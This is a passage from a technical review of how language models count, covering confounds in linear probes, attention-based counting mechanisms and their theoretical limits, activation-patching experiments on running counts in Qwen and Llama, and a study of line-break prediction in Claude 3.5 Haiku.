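A probe at the answer position may still respond to the length of the prompt instead of the count. Venkatesh's 13 prompts differ only in how many times they repeat a one-token word, so the length in tokens is always the count plus a constant. A linear regression of the count on prompt length would have an R² of exactly 1, and these prompts alone therefore can't show which of the two the probe responds to.

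The list with nine apples and a banana could show whether the probe responds to the number of apples or to the length of the list. The probe should predict 9 in the first case and 10 in the second. The model itself, Qwen2.5-3B, answers 10. That fits a model that relies on length, but it could also have counted all the words and ignored the instruction to count only apples.

Venkatesh also compared lists of repeated words with lists of different words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's average error in layers 8 to 11 was 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words. The model miscounts ten repeated words but correctly counts ten different ones, so Venkatesh concludes that the count appears to be clearer in the case the model gets wrong. But the lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the count more accurately. A simpler explanation is that different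 words add variation unrelated to the count, while the repeated-word prompts vary only in the count. The probe for different words was also trained on only 11 prompts.

The lists that Ait Hou and colleagues used for their probes have much the same problem. In their examples, a list of five common words takes five tokens and a list of eleven takes eleven. The words vary from list to list and all come from the same 48 nouns, so a probe could not predict a list's length well from the particular words in it. But it could still rely on the number of tokens. The same applies to Garcia's test of list length, which puts the items into a fixed template. The probe in that test was right every time.

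Garcia's entity-counting prompts make it harder for a probe to infer the count from passage length. Each of the six counts appears equally often with every combination of passage length, number of distractors and spacing, and the prompts with counts from 1 to 9 follow the same scheme. Length alone should therefore predict very little about the count. This balance, together with the use of a single position, makes the answer-position result for Qwen3-8B the most convincing of the probe scores. However, the result comes from synthetic passages about animals, so it can't be assumed to hold for the other tasks.

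For letters, the likely confound is word length, since words with three e's tend to be longer than words with one. Datta and colleagues chose equal numbers of words for most counts but did not match the words by length. A probe could do better than chance by combining the spelling of the last token with a rough estimate of the word's length. This probably would not be enough to produce accuracies above 80%, but the size of the effect is unknown.

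In a more extreme example, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied how vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, count objects. In *Counting Circuits*, they warn that simple synthetic data make probe results unreliable, because a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy even before the model has processed the input. This is plausible for their own test images, which each show one to ten non-overlapping black dots of the same size on a white background. The total black area is proportional to the number of dots, so a weighted sum of the pixels gives the count without any counting by the model.

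Whether this happens depends on how the researcher combines the inputs. Che and colleagues trained their own probe, a small neural network, on activations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over the parts of the image that contain objects. An average does not grow just because there are more identical dots. The probe's accuracy started low and rose sharply between layers 15 and 23, where other experiments showed information moving from the image to the text positions.

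Adding up the input vectors of all the tokens in a text would be equivalent to adding up the pixels in an image. Ten copies of "apple" would contribute ten copies of the same vector, and a linear probe could read the number from the sum before the first layer. The language-model probes discussed here do not receive such a sum, and the R² of −0.17 before the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B confirms that the last position starts without the count. This control does not remove the problem of length, because once attention has combined information from the whole prompt, the last position may contain a trace of how long the prompt is.

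### When the model is wrong

A probe's accuracy could also come mainly from the prompts that the model answers correctly, so Ait Hou and colleagues report accuracy separately for the prompts each model got wrong. The last column of the table shows results for a second probe, which they trained to predict the model's answer instead of the true count.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy, all lists | Probe's accuracy when the model is wrong | Answer probe's accuracy when the model is wrong |
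|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 96% | 86% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 93% | 89% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 98% | 96% | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40% | 94% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 96% | 95% | 73% |

The gap between the probe and the model is clearest at the odd lengths that Qwen 2.5 32B gets wrong. With eleven items, the probe was right for 85% of the lists and the model for 5%. With fifteen items, the figures were 93% and 0%. The probe was less accurate on some longer lists, falling to 75% at twelve items. This may partly explain why it was right 85% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 95% when the model was right.

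The number of cases in which the probe is right and the model is wrong reveals little about the model, because any accurate way of counting will produce a large total when the model is unreliable. For OLMo 2 32B, there were 346 such cases among 520 lists, or 66.5%. Multiplying the probe's accuracy by the model's error rate gives almost the same figure (0.962 × 0.698, or 67.1%), and for each of the seven models, the total was within about two percentage points of the product. A short script that counts the spaces in each list would be right in all 363 cases in which OLMo was wrong, without revealing anything about OLMo.

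The agreement with the product shows that the probe's errors are largely independent of the model's. If the probe just followed the model's answers, it would fail whenever the model failed, and the total would be close to zero. Ait Hou and colleagues compared the probe with several baselines to find out whether its success on the wrong answers shows anything beyond this independence.

The first is a permutation test. They randomly reassigned the true counts to the prompts, retrained the probe and measured its accuracy on prompts outside the training set. Accuracy averaged about 7% over five permutations, close to the 1 in 13 expected from guessing among 13 lengths. The high scores are therefore not a side effect of fitting thousands of weights to a few hundred prompts. Garcia ran a similar test with 200 permutations. The highest R² was 0.045, compared with 0.990 for the real counts. The same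 kind of probe also scored close to zero on the answers to mathematical word problems. But permuting the counts also breaks their link with prompt length, so this test cannot show whether the probe uses the count or the prompt length.

A model's errors cluster at certain list lengths, so random guessing is also too weak a baseline for them. In Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, 69% of the cases in which only the probe was right came from lists of 11, 13 or 15 items. Always guessing the most common true count among a model's errors would be right 11% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, which is still far below the probe's 85% to 96%.

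The answer probe tests whether the activations mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give. On the wrong answers, it was right 40% to 76% of the time, well below the probe for the true count. The gap is large for the Qwen models and smaller for OLMo and Llama, whose wrong answers cluster on fewer numbers.

When the answer is a single token, the last-layer vector at the answer position completely determines it, so the activations must contain the answer. The answer probe misses it because ridge regression fits numbers that rise steadily, and the models' answers don't rise steadily with the number of items. If lists of eleven and twelve items both produce "12", and lists of fifteen produce "14", no straight line fits well. The comparison therefore shows that the true count follows a simpler pattern in the activations than the answer does, not that the activations contain more information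 about it.

In 2019, before the work on counting, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, the best-known control of this kind for probes in general. Control tasks test for memorisation. A probe for parts of speech, for example, might memorise that "table" is usually a noun without finding anything about grammar in the activations. The researcher therefore gives each word a fixed random label and trains a second probe to predict these labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, memorisation could explain the original result too. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

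Datta and colleagues decided against control tasks for their letter counts because they had already split the vocabulary so that no test word appeared in training. They split the tokens the same way for the single-token tests. Memorising that "apple" has two p's would not help with a new word. The split is a good defence against memorisation, but not against cues such as word length, which also apply to new words.

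Ait Hou and colleagues used a comparable test for whole numbers. They removed all lists of one length from the training data and asked the probe to predict that length. It was right more than 70% of the time for lengths 11 to 14, but the method fails for lengths beyond the training range. Its success within that range means the probe cannot simply have learned a separate pattern for each number. The activations for 11 items must lie roughly between those for 10 and 12. Prompt length could produce the same ordering, so even this test doesn't rule out that the probe reads prompt length rather than the count.

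### Other items and other wording

Training a probe on one kind of item and testing it on another could show whether it tracks count or length. Eleven common words take eleven tokens, whereas one of Ait Hou and colleagues' lists of eleven random strings takes 49. A probe trained on the words would greatly overcount the random strings if it had learned length, but should still be right if it had learned the number of items. Ait Hou and colleagues include such a test on Qwen 2.5 32B in their methods, but the probe accuracies they discuss all come from common words.

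Garcia tested a wider range of items, using prompts about eight kinds of thing, from dogs and birds to tools and books, in eight styles that included a recipe, a news item and a conversation. On 540 prompts, the R² for Qwen3-8B reached 0.996 at layer 1, and 96.3% of the probe's predictions rounded to the right number. The model itself answered 88.7% of the prompts correctly. Garcia set aside three of the eight kinds to test transfer, but the results reported for them come from retraining the digit rows of the output layer, so they don't show how well a probe trained on some kinds of item would read the count for others.

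A linear probe could also read the count when the question did not ask for a number. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to say which of two animals a passage mentioned more often. A probe at layer 2 predicted the number of mentions of the first animal with an R² of 0.9998, although the model's answers were no better than chance. The experiment was small, with 136 test prompts and a single random seed.

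Some evidence suggests that a probe trained on one kind of prompt would not work well on a very different kind. Garcia trained separate probes on 400 natural-language prompts and 400 synthetic ones and compared the probes' weight vectors. Ignoring sign, their average cosine similarity was 0.114, where 0 means the vectors are perpendicular and 1 means they point in the same or exactly opposite directions. Garcia concludes that the model stores counts in a different subspace for each format.

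Comparing the two probes' weights cannot show whether they read the same count. The weights are more similar than chance would produce, since two random directions in a vector with 4,096 entries have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012. And when many entries of the activations change together, two quite different sets of weights can give almost the same predictions. Running each probe on the other format's prompts would test more directly whether the probes agree on the number even where their weights differ.

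## How attention can turn a number of items into a signal

In Venkatesh's test of Llama-3.2-1B, most of the information about the count reached the last token of the prompt in the first layer. Attention must therefore have turned a number of tokens into a quantity that one position can hold. This is not straightforward because attention averages its inputs, and an average does not grow with the number of inputs.

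### Why an average loses the count

Suppose a head reads n copies of "apple" and nothing else. The copies have identical vectors, so each gets a weight of 1/n. If the value of each copy is v, the head's output is

n · (1/n) · v = v

whether n is 3 or 300. In a mixed list, only the proportions survive. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100". Without information about position or order, attention produces the same representation for both, although the second string has twice as many zeros.

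Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, found this problem in small transformers they trained to write a running count, from 1 to 50, under a row of identical a's. Models with no position information got only 2% of the counts right, even within the range they had trained on, which is the score a model would get by always giving the same number. Models with rotary position embeddings, the kind that Llama and Qwen use, also scored 2%. Rotary embeddings change how well queries and keys match but don't change the values, so the average of identical values is still v. Models that added position information to the token vectors reached 100% on the trained counts.

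Proportions are enough to compare counts. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that a transformer without position information can decide any inequality between polynomials in the counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. Averaging divides each count by the length of the text, and further layers can multiply these fractions. If every term has the same degree, all the terms are divided by the same positive number, so the result of the comparison doesn't change. Sälzer and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 500 letters. The models made such comparisons with 99% accuracy at those lengths and with 94% to 97% accuracy on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. But these comparisons give only yes-or-no answers, so a model can determine that there are more cats than dogs without determining that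 there are three cats.

### Adding one fixed token

A single token that appears exactly once in every prompt makes the count recoverable. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, used this method in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One head gives the same high score to the n matching items and to a start token, and very low scores to everything else. The weight is then split equally among n + 1 tokens, so the start token receives

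x = 1 / (n + 1)

If the start token's value has a component of 1 in some direction and the items' values have a component of 0, the head writes x into the residual stream along that direction. The gap between neighbouring counts is

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

| Items | Weight on the start token | Gap to the next count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.024 |
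| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0076 |
| 11 | 0.083 | 0.0064 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The gap shrinks roughly with the square of the count, so large counts need more numerical precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. If the weight is stored in that format, neighbouring counts begin to round to the same value at about 180 items. This can happen at much lower counts when the head's output is added to the residual stream, because bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, which is more than the gap between 10 and 11. The head can compensate by giving the start token a larger value, which magnifies all the gaps.

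The model can also change the start token's score. If that score is higher than the items' score by ln γ, the start token's weight becomes γ/(n + γ), and the gap between its weights for n and n + 1 items becomes γ/((n + γ)(n + 1 + γ)). *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses this more general form. At ten items, raising γ from 1 to about 10 increases the gap from 0.0076 to 0.024. With the best γ for each count, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, but a γ that suits 100 items makes small counts harder to tell apart.

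The head must also ignore everything that isn't an item. Suppose m other tokens have scores that are lower by T. With γ back at 1, the start token's weight is then

x = 1 / (n + 1 + m · e^(−T))

so the signal is the same as if there were m · e^(−T) extra items. With T = 7, a thousand irrelevant tokens add about 0.9 of an item, and ten thousand add about 9. To keep the excess below half an item in a passage of 10,000 tokens, T has to be at least 9.9. The required difference grows only with the logarithm of the length, but a head that filters well enough for a short passage may not do so for a long one.

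### Turning the weight back into a number

The count is still in an inconvenient form, because more items produce a smaller signal. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights. For counting, it creates an attention layer that computes x = 1/(n + 1), followed by a feed-forward layer that computes

n = 1/x − 1

This inversion multiplies a small error in x by about (n + 1)². For the result to round to 10, x must lie between 0.0870 and 0.0952. For 100, it must lie between 0.00985 and 0.00995.

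A feed-forward layer with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, can only approximate this curve with straight pieces. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) state in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that the layer's width has to grow in proportion to the context length. That seems too strict if the result only has to round to the right number. One straight piece can cover every count from 83 to 100 with an error below one half, and about √n pieces are enough for counts up to n. Even so, a layer of fixed width can't recover arbitrarily large counts from the signal.

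A language model can avoid the inversion altogether, since it only has to choose a token. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, proved that a feed-forward layer with a single hidden unit can be enough if every possible count has its own output score. For example, let t(c) = 1/(c + 1) be the signal that c items would produce, and give the answer c the score

2 · t(c) · x − t(c)² = x² − (x − t(c))²

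The left side is linear in x, so an output layer can compute it. The right side is largest when t(c) is closest to x, so the correct count scores highest. But its score exceeds another count's by the square of the difference between their values of t. With ten items, "10" scores only 0.00006 higher than "11", unless larger weights magnify the difference.

Shaffy and colleagues compared the two kinds of output. Choosing among separate scores works with weights of limited size, but it needs one stored vector for each count, and the correct answer's lead over the others shrinks as the range of counts grows. A language model has such vectors for numbers that are single tokens, but it also uses them when those numbers appear in text for other reasons.

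### What normalisation changes

If the output is a single number, and no feed-forward layer helps to compute it, the weights have to grow with the counting range. Shaffy and colleagues studied this case with a one-layer, one-head model that counts the spaces in a text. One solution is to make γ so large that the signal changes by almost the same amount for each item. A linear output can then multiply the items' share of the attention by γ:

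estimate = γ · n / (n + γ)

With γ = 200, this gives 0.995 for one item and 9.52 for ten, both of which round to the right count. For eleven items it gives 10.43, which rounds to 10. To count further, the model needs a larger γ and larger weights.

Without normalisation, the size of the largest weight vector needed to count up to L grows in proportion to L. Normalising after attention raises this to L^(3/2) if the scale is fixed, but lowers it to L^(3/4) if the scale is learned. Normalisation removes the vector's length and keeps its direction, so the count becomes an angle and successive counts lie on an arc. Near its start, the arc stays almost straight for longer than the softmax curve stays linear. If the items contribute a tenth as much as the start token, softmax shrinks the estimate by about 10%, whereas normalising the vector's length shrinks it by about 0.5%.

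Normalising before attention with a fixed scale limits how large the scores can be, and therefore γ, so the maximum count is of the order of e^√d, where d is the width of the vectors. That is about 55 for a width of 16, but a 28-digit number for Qwen3-8B's width of 4,096. A learned scale or learned query and key matrices remove this limit, so the limit doesn't explain why pretrained models miscount short lists.

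### How much the width matters

Yehudai and colleagues studied a counting task in which the model must say how often the last token occurs in the text. If the model's vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, every token can have its own direction. Attention can then average the whole text into a histogram, and the feed-forward layer can read the last token's entry. Once the vocabulary size exceeds the number of dimensions, the directions overlap and other tokens distort that entry. If the vocabulary size is at least twice the number of dimensions, the histogram method has an error of order √n or more on some texts of n tokens.

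That does not rule out other methods. The last token can instead attend only to copies of itself, which needs a width of little more than the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For transformers in general, Yehudai and colleagues proved the bound

error ≥ N/2 − (H · K₁ · K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

for at least one text with N copies of a token followed by a query token. Here m is the vocabulary size, d the width, H the number of heads per layer, and L the number of layers. R limits the length of the token vectors, while K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention values and the feed-forward layers can stretch differences between vectors. The proof takes the two most similar tokens in the vocabulary and asks for the count of one of them in a text full of either. The correct answers differ by N, but the inputs are so alike that a network with limited stretching gives similar answers to both. A larger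 vocabulary forces some tokens closer together and raises the minimum error.

For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, this bound rules out almost nothing. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003, so the subtracted term is more than 300 times (H · K₁ · K₂)^L · R. Unless that product is very small, the bound does not rule out zero error on a list of 20 items.

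Yehudai and colleagues also trained models with widths of 16, 32 and 64 on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Relative error rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average count, though the decline came at larger vocabularies in wider models. They describe a sharp transition where vocabulary size equals width, but they also describe the curves as deteriorating steadily. The task also changed as the vocabulary grew, because the models had to report the frequency of every token in it. In a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 512, the average count is about 0.2, so a small absolute error becomes a large relative one.

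Behrens and colleagues found models that counted almost perfectly with vectors much narrower than the vocabulary. With 32 symbols and texts of ten tokens, the narrowest successful models had a width of about seven. Softmax helps because a large enough difference in score suppresses tokens that are similar but don't match.

### Which solutions training finds

Training sometimes finds the weights that the start-token method needs, though a proof that such weights exist doesn't guarantee this. Weiss and colleagues trained a model with one layer and one head to report how often each token occurs in a text. With a start token, the model reached 100% test accuracy, and its attention pattern matched the RASP program. Without a start token, the program needs two heads. In that setting, models with two heads averaged 99.9% accuracy, and models with one head averaged 91.9%.

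Behrens and colleagues distinguished two strategies on the same task. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens, and the feed-forward layer only has to read out the result. In inventory-based counting, attention mixes the tokens together, and the feed-forward layer has a hidden unit for each symbol in the alphabet. Models with softmax attention and a start token learned to count with only one or two hidden units. Without the start token, softmax models came close to 100% accuracy only when their width and number of hidden units were both at least as large as the alphabet.

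To test whether one of the relation-based models used the start token, researchers fed its feed-forward layer artificial mixtures of token vectors. Changing the start token's share changed the predicted count in much the same way whichever other tokens were in the mixture. The model's learned weights differed from those in the proof, but it used the same signal.

Behrens and colleagues built a working model by hand with a width of four, but their training runs never produced a working model that narrow. They suspect that the hand-built solution is hard to learn because it requires very high numerical precision.

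Shaffy and colleagues trained six small models without normalisation to count up to 250. After 20 million updates, the models' outputs rounded to the right answer on about 99% of the held-out inputs, but only one of the six models was right on every possible input. The weights became large enough early in training, while γ grew much more slowly. A different optimiser worked better on models with normalisation after attention. With each weight vector's size capped at 3,000, it reached a count of 10,000, although weights within that cap allow counts up to about 86,500.

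### Counting beyond the trained range

A model that counts correctly up to 50 may fail at 51, partly because it has never had to produce "51". Chang and Bisk removed this obstacle by starting each text with a number and having the model count on from there. For example, a text might start at 40 and contain 30 items. This way, the model learned to write numbers up to 100 without seeing more than 50 items in a text. They then tested it on texts with 51 to 100 items.

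They also trained models to count ten kinds of token separately, with at most ten of each, and tested them on texts longer than any in training. Another task required only the last digit of the count. The table shows the accuracy of four-layer models beyond the trained range, in the best of five training runs.

| Position information | 51–100 items | Longer texts, small counts | Last digit only |
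|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 100% | 12% |
| Sinusoidal | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned vector for each position | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Single number for each position | 84% | 98% | 12% |
| Rotary | 99% | 53% | 12% |

No scheme did well on all three tasks. Rotary embeddings were the best for larger counts and the worst for counting one kind of token in a longer text. Chang and Bisk suggest that rotary embeddings favour recent tokens, which makes it hard for a head to weight all matching items equally. Models with rotary embeddings also succeeded on larger counts only when the test texts were not much longer than the training texts, and failed when they were four times as long.

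When Chang and Bisk added the number sequence from 1 to 100 to the training data, the models learned to continue the sequence, but their accuracy on more than 50 items remained at zero. Training them to count another symbol up to 100 helped much more. Models that had counted b's up to 100 but a's only up to 50 could usually count a's beyond 50, and those with rotary embeddings did so perfectly.

A person can keep counting by adding one for each new item, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) points out that this limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, so in a single pass it has to count a long list in parallel. A recurrent network instead processes one token at a time and updates the same state after each. In Chang and Bisk's tests, a one-layer LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, generalised perfectly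 on every task.

Shaffy and colleagues suggest another reason why models fail on longer lists. Training may make the weights only as large as the list lengths seen in training require, and the weights are then fixed. The estimate with γ = 200 would then be right for every list of up to ten items and wrong at eleven, even though the model had learned a sound method. This is a hypothesis about large models, since the proof covers only a single attention layer.

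### What follows for pretrained models

None of these results rules out a pretrained model counting to 20 in one pass. Its prompt usually starts with a fixed token, its vectors are wide, and its output layer can give each small number its own score. The errors on lists of 11 or 15 words therefore come from what the model has learned rather than from limits of its architecture.

The theory predicts that accuracy will fall as counts grow, because neighbouring signals move closer together, and that irrelevant tokens will be harder to exclude in long passages. It also predicts that models will do better on counts that appeared often in their training data. Yehudai and colleagues tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and found that errors grew with text length in all of them. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini made much smaller errors than Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers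 attribute this difference to training on more code, mathematics and synthetic data, but the models differ in other ways too.

Crowding doesn't explain Qwen 2.5 32B's bias toward even numbers, since it should make eleven items slightly easier to count than twelve. The proofs also don't show which method a pretrained model uses. It could add up partial counts across its dozens of layers or, in a list of identical items, subtract the position of the first item from that of the last. To tell these methods apart, researchers need to measure the attention heads and the activations at each item.

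## The running count at each item and its geometry

If a model counts as it reads, its activations at the third apple in a list should differ from those at the fourth in a way that later layers can use as a number. A probe can find such a difference but can't show that the rest of the network uses it. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) instead had the model itself convert the activations at an item into a number.

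### Reading a number from a single item

The researchers built CountScope, a form of activation patching, because the logit lens was too noisy when they applied it to numbers. CountScope uses a short prompt that contains a placeholder item and asks how many such items there are. The researchers run the model on a longer list, save the activations at one item, and copy them over the activations at the placeholder. If the model now answers "4", the copied activations contained a count of 4 in a form that the rest of the network can use.

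Most of the text experiments used Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, and comma-separated lists of one to nine fruits. Some lists repeated one word, and in others every fruit was different. The table shows the probability the model gave to an item's number when the copied activations came from the item itself or from the comma just before it.

| Item's number | Item, repeated word | Item, different fruits | Comma before it, repeated word | Comma before it, different fruits |
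|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

When the list repeats one word, the activations at each item encode its position in the list. When the fruits differ, the signal for the correct number fades after the third item, and the most likely answer is 5 at every item from the fifth to the ninth. At the seventh and eighth items, the correct number's probability is below the one-in-nine chance level, although Hasani and colleagues call the pattern slightly weaker. The count may still be present in a form that CountScope cannot transfer, since the activations at "plum" also encode the word's meaning.

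### The count at the commas

Qwen2.5 7B nevertheless gave the right total for every list of different fruits. The numbers carried at the commas may explain how. Every comma except the first carries the number of the item that comes next, so the third comma carries a 4. The first comma carries a 1. Because every comma is the same token, its number may be easier to separate from other information than the number at a fruit.

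To test whether the answer depends on the commas, the researchers replaced the activations at every comma with those from the first comma. The score for the correct total fell by 0.75 on average for repeated words and by 0.97 for lists of different fruits.

Changing the commas in the text itself had a similar effect. With the question before the list, Qwen2.5 7B counted a repeated word correctly 92% of the time with normal commas and 100% with none. Its accuracy fell to 14% when the researchers deleted only some of the commas, making them irregular. Llama 3 depended more on commas, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 25% without them. These differences fit Dai and Fan's finding that changing the separator can greatly change how far a model counts.

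### How the count passes from item to item

Two kinds of patch between lists show whether the model uses these numbers. Suppose one list has five apples and another has four. The researchers copy the model's activations at the last two apples of the longer list, and at the comma between them, over those at the first two apples of the shorter list. The shorter list still has four apples, so a model that adds up one mark per apple should answer 4. If the model instead adds one to the latest number, it should continue from 5 and answer 7.

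Alternatively, the researchers copy the last apple of one list over the last apple of another. When an apple from the end of an eight-item list replaces the fifth apple of a five-item list, the answer tends towards 8. The reverse patch doesn't produce a 5. It tends to produce a 7, the number at the seventh apple, which the patch left alone. Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the largest count present:

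predicted answer = max(N_source, N_target − k)

where N_source and N_target are the lengths of the two lists and k is the number of items copied. The next table gives the average probability of the answer that each hypothesis predicts.

| Patch | Qwen2.5, question first | Llama 3, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from one copied item | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
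| Continue from two copied items | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Largest count, one copied item | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Largest count, two copied items | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

With the question first and two copied items, both predictions do well. But copying a single apple almost never makes the model continue from it. This conflicts with Hasani and colleagues' description of the counter as memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the latest count, because one copied apple should then be enough. Their summary score for that case is still 0.23 in Qwen2.5, entirely because the original answer's probability falls. The score averages that fall with the rise in the predicted answer's probability.

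The effects are much weaker when the question comes after the list, although Qwen2.5 counts repeated words equally well in both orders. The activations in the list cannot depend on a later question, so the models may build a count that transfers to other lists mainly when the question comes first. When the question comes last, the answer still depends on the last item. Setting that item's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct total by 0.95, more than doing so for any other item.

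When a list groups fruits by type, the model counts each group separately. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the counts at the last item of each group are 2, 3 and 4, rather than 2, 5 and 9. If four more apples follow the oranges, the apple count restarts and ends at 4 instead of 6. But if only one other fruit comes between the apples, the count continues. This matters for counting entities, such as the cats mentioned in a text, because they can be far apart. If the count restarted along the way, a model that used the count at the last cat as its answer would undercount.

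When the question came before the list, Llama 3 gave the correct total for every list of different fruits but for only 1.4% of lists with repeated fruits. Separate counters could also explain this result, since the model might then have no single number for the whole list. Or it may have interpreted "items" as kinds of fruit.

The researchers also copied only the activations up to a certain layer and let the model compute the rest. The counts from 1 to 9 became readable in order between about layer 5 and layer 16. They infer that a transformer's depth limits how far it can count. At this rate of about 1.4 layers per item, 28 layers would be enough for roughly 17 items. This is implausible as a general rule, because Claude Opus 4.6 would then need more than 800 layers to reach its capacity of 618. Probes also find the count in much earlier layers of other models. The later layers may be putting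 the count into a form that carries over when an item's activations are copied into a new context.

### Counting characters to break a line

Some text has a fixed maximum line width, and a model that continues it must predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including a space and a full stop, so the model should predict a line break. In a similar prompt, the next word is "tin", which fits.

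The model's input doesn't include the number of characters in each token or the width of the lines. The researchers tested widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, and the model still handled all of them, predicting the line breaks with high probability by the third line of a text.

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985. To find the shape of this representation, the researchers averaged the activations for each of 150 character counts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the averages. In the space of those six directions, the averages lie along a twisting curve, in order of character count.

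The curve can keep neighbouring counts apart using vectors of similar length. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps, and normalisation removes differences in length anyway.

Attention builds this curve with a version of the fixed-token method. Some heads attend to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over the tokens that follow. Each head switches at a different distance, so together they indicate how many tokens the line contains. They multiply that number by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

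The model next has to compare the current count with the line width, which the activations at earlier line breaks carry on a curve of their own. Before the comparison the two curves are only weakly aligned, and the highest cosine similarity between a count and a width is about 0.25. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the curves through their query and key matrices until the highest similarity is close to 1. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the match between a count i and a width k is

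score(i, k) = cos(θ(i) + δ − θ(k))

where θ gives each number's angle on the circle and δ is the head's offset. The score peaks when the count is a fixed distance below the width, so the head attends to the line break when the line is nearly full. With one dimension, the score would be proportional to i × k. It would keep growing with both numbers and have no peak where they nearly match.

A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together give a distinct output for every distance in the relevant range. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary in the combined space can separate the words that fit from those that don't. In real text, this boundary separated them with an AUC of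 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve. Removing its six directions greatly worsened the predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The researchers also replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the one for another count c,

h̃ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

where μ is the average activation at a given count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they limited the replacement to the six directions.

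The model succeeds partly because the task tolerates imprecision. After layer 1, a set of probes for the individual counts had a typical error of five characters. If errors of that size were normally distributed, only about 8% of the estimates would round to the exact number. But an error of a few characters matters only when the next word almost fills the line. The model also doesn't have to express the count as a digit, and line breaks are so common in training data that even very small models learn to predict them.

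The mechanism can still fail. The string "@@" marks a position in files that list changes to code, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a line break. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only moderate effects.

### A running index in long passages

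Shan and colleagues looked for a running index under harder conditions, with one to ten city records in about 10,000 tokens of essays. They used ridge regression to predict each record's place in the count (first, second and so on) from the activations at its last token. On new passages, the predictions reached an R² of 0.910 in Qwen3-8B and 0.827 in Gemma-4-E4B.

They also tried nearest-centroid classification, which averages the activations of all training records with the same index into a centroid and gives each new record the index of the nearest centroid. Its accuracy was 46% in Qwen and 40% in Gemma, where guessing would give 10%. The centroids form a simple shape, with three directions holding about 98% of the variance among them, but the individual records spread so widely around the centroids that neighbouring indices overlap.

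The R² values and the accuracies agree well, although they look contradictory. Every passage has a first record but only one in ten has a tenth record, so the variance of the index is just 6. Converting the R² values to rounding accuracy, as for the earlier probes, gives predicted accuracies of about 50% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

Even this weak signal may partly reflect position, since later records tend to appear further into the passage. Removing the two opening sentences that describe the task barely changed the arrangement of the centroids, so the models form it without being told in advance to count.

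### Crowding at large counts

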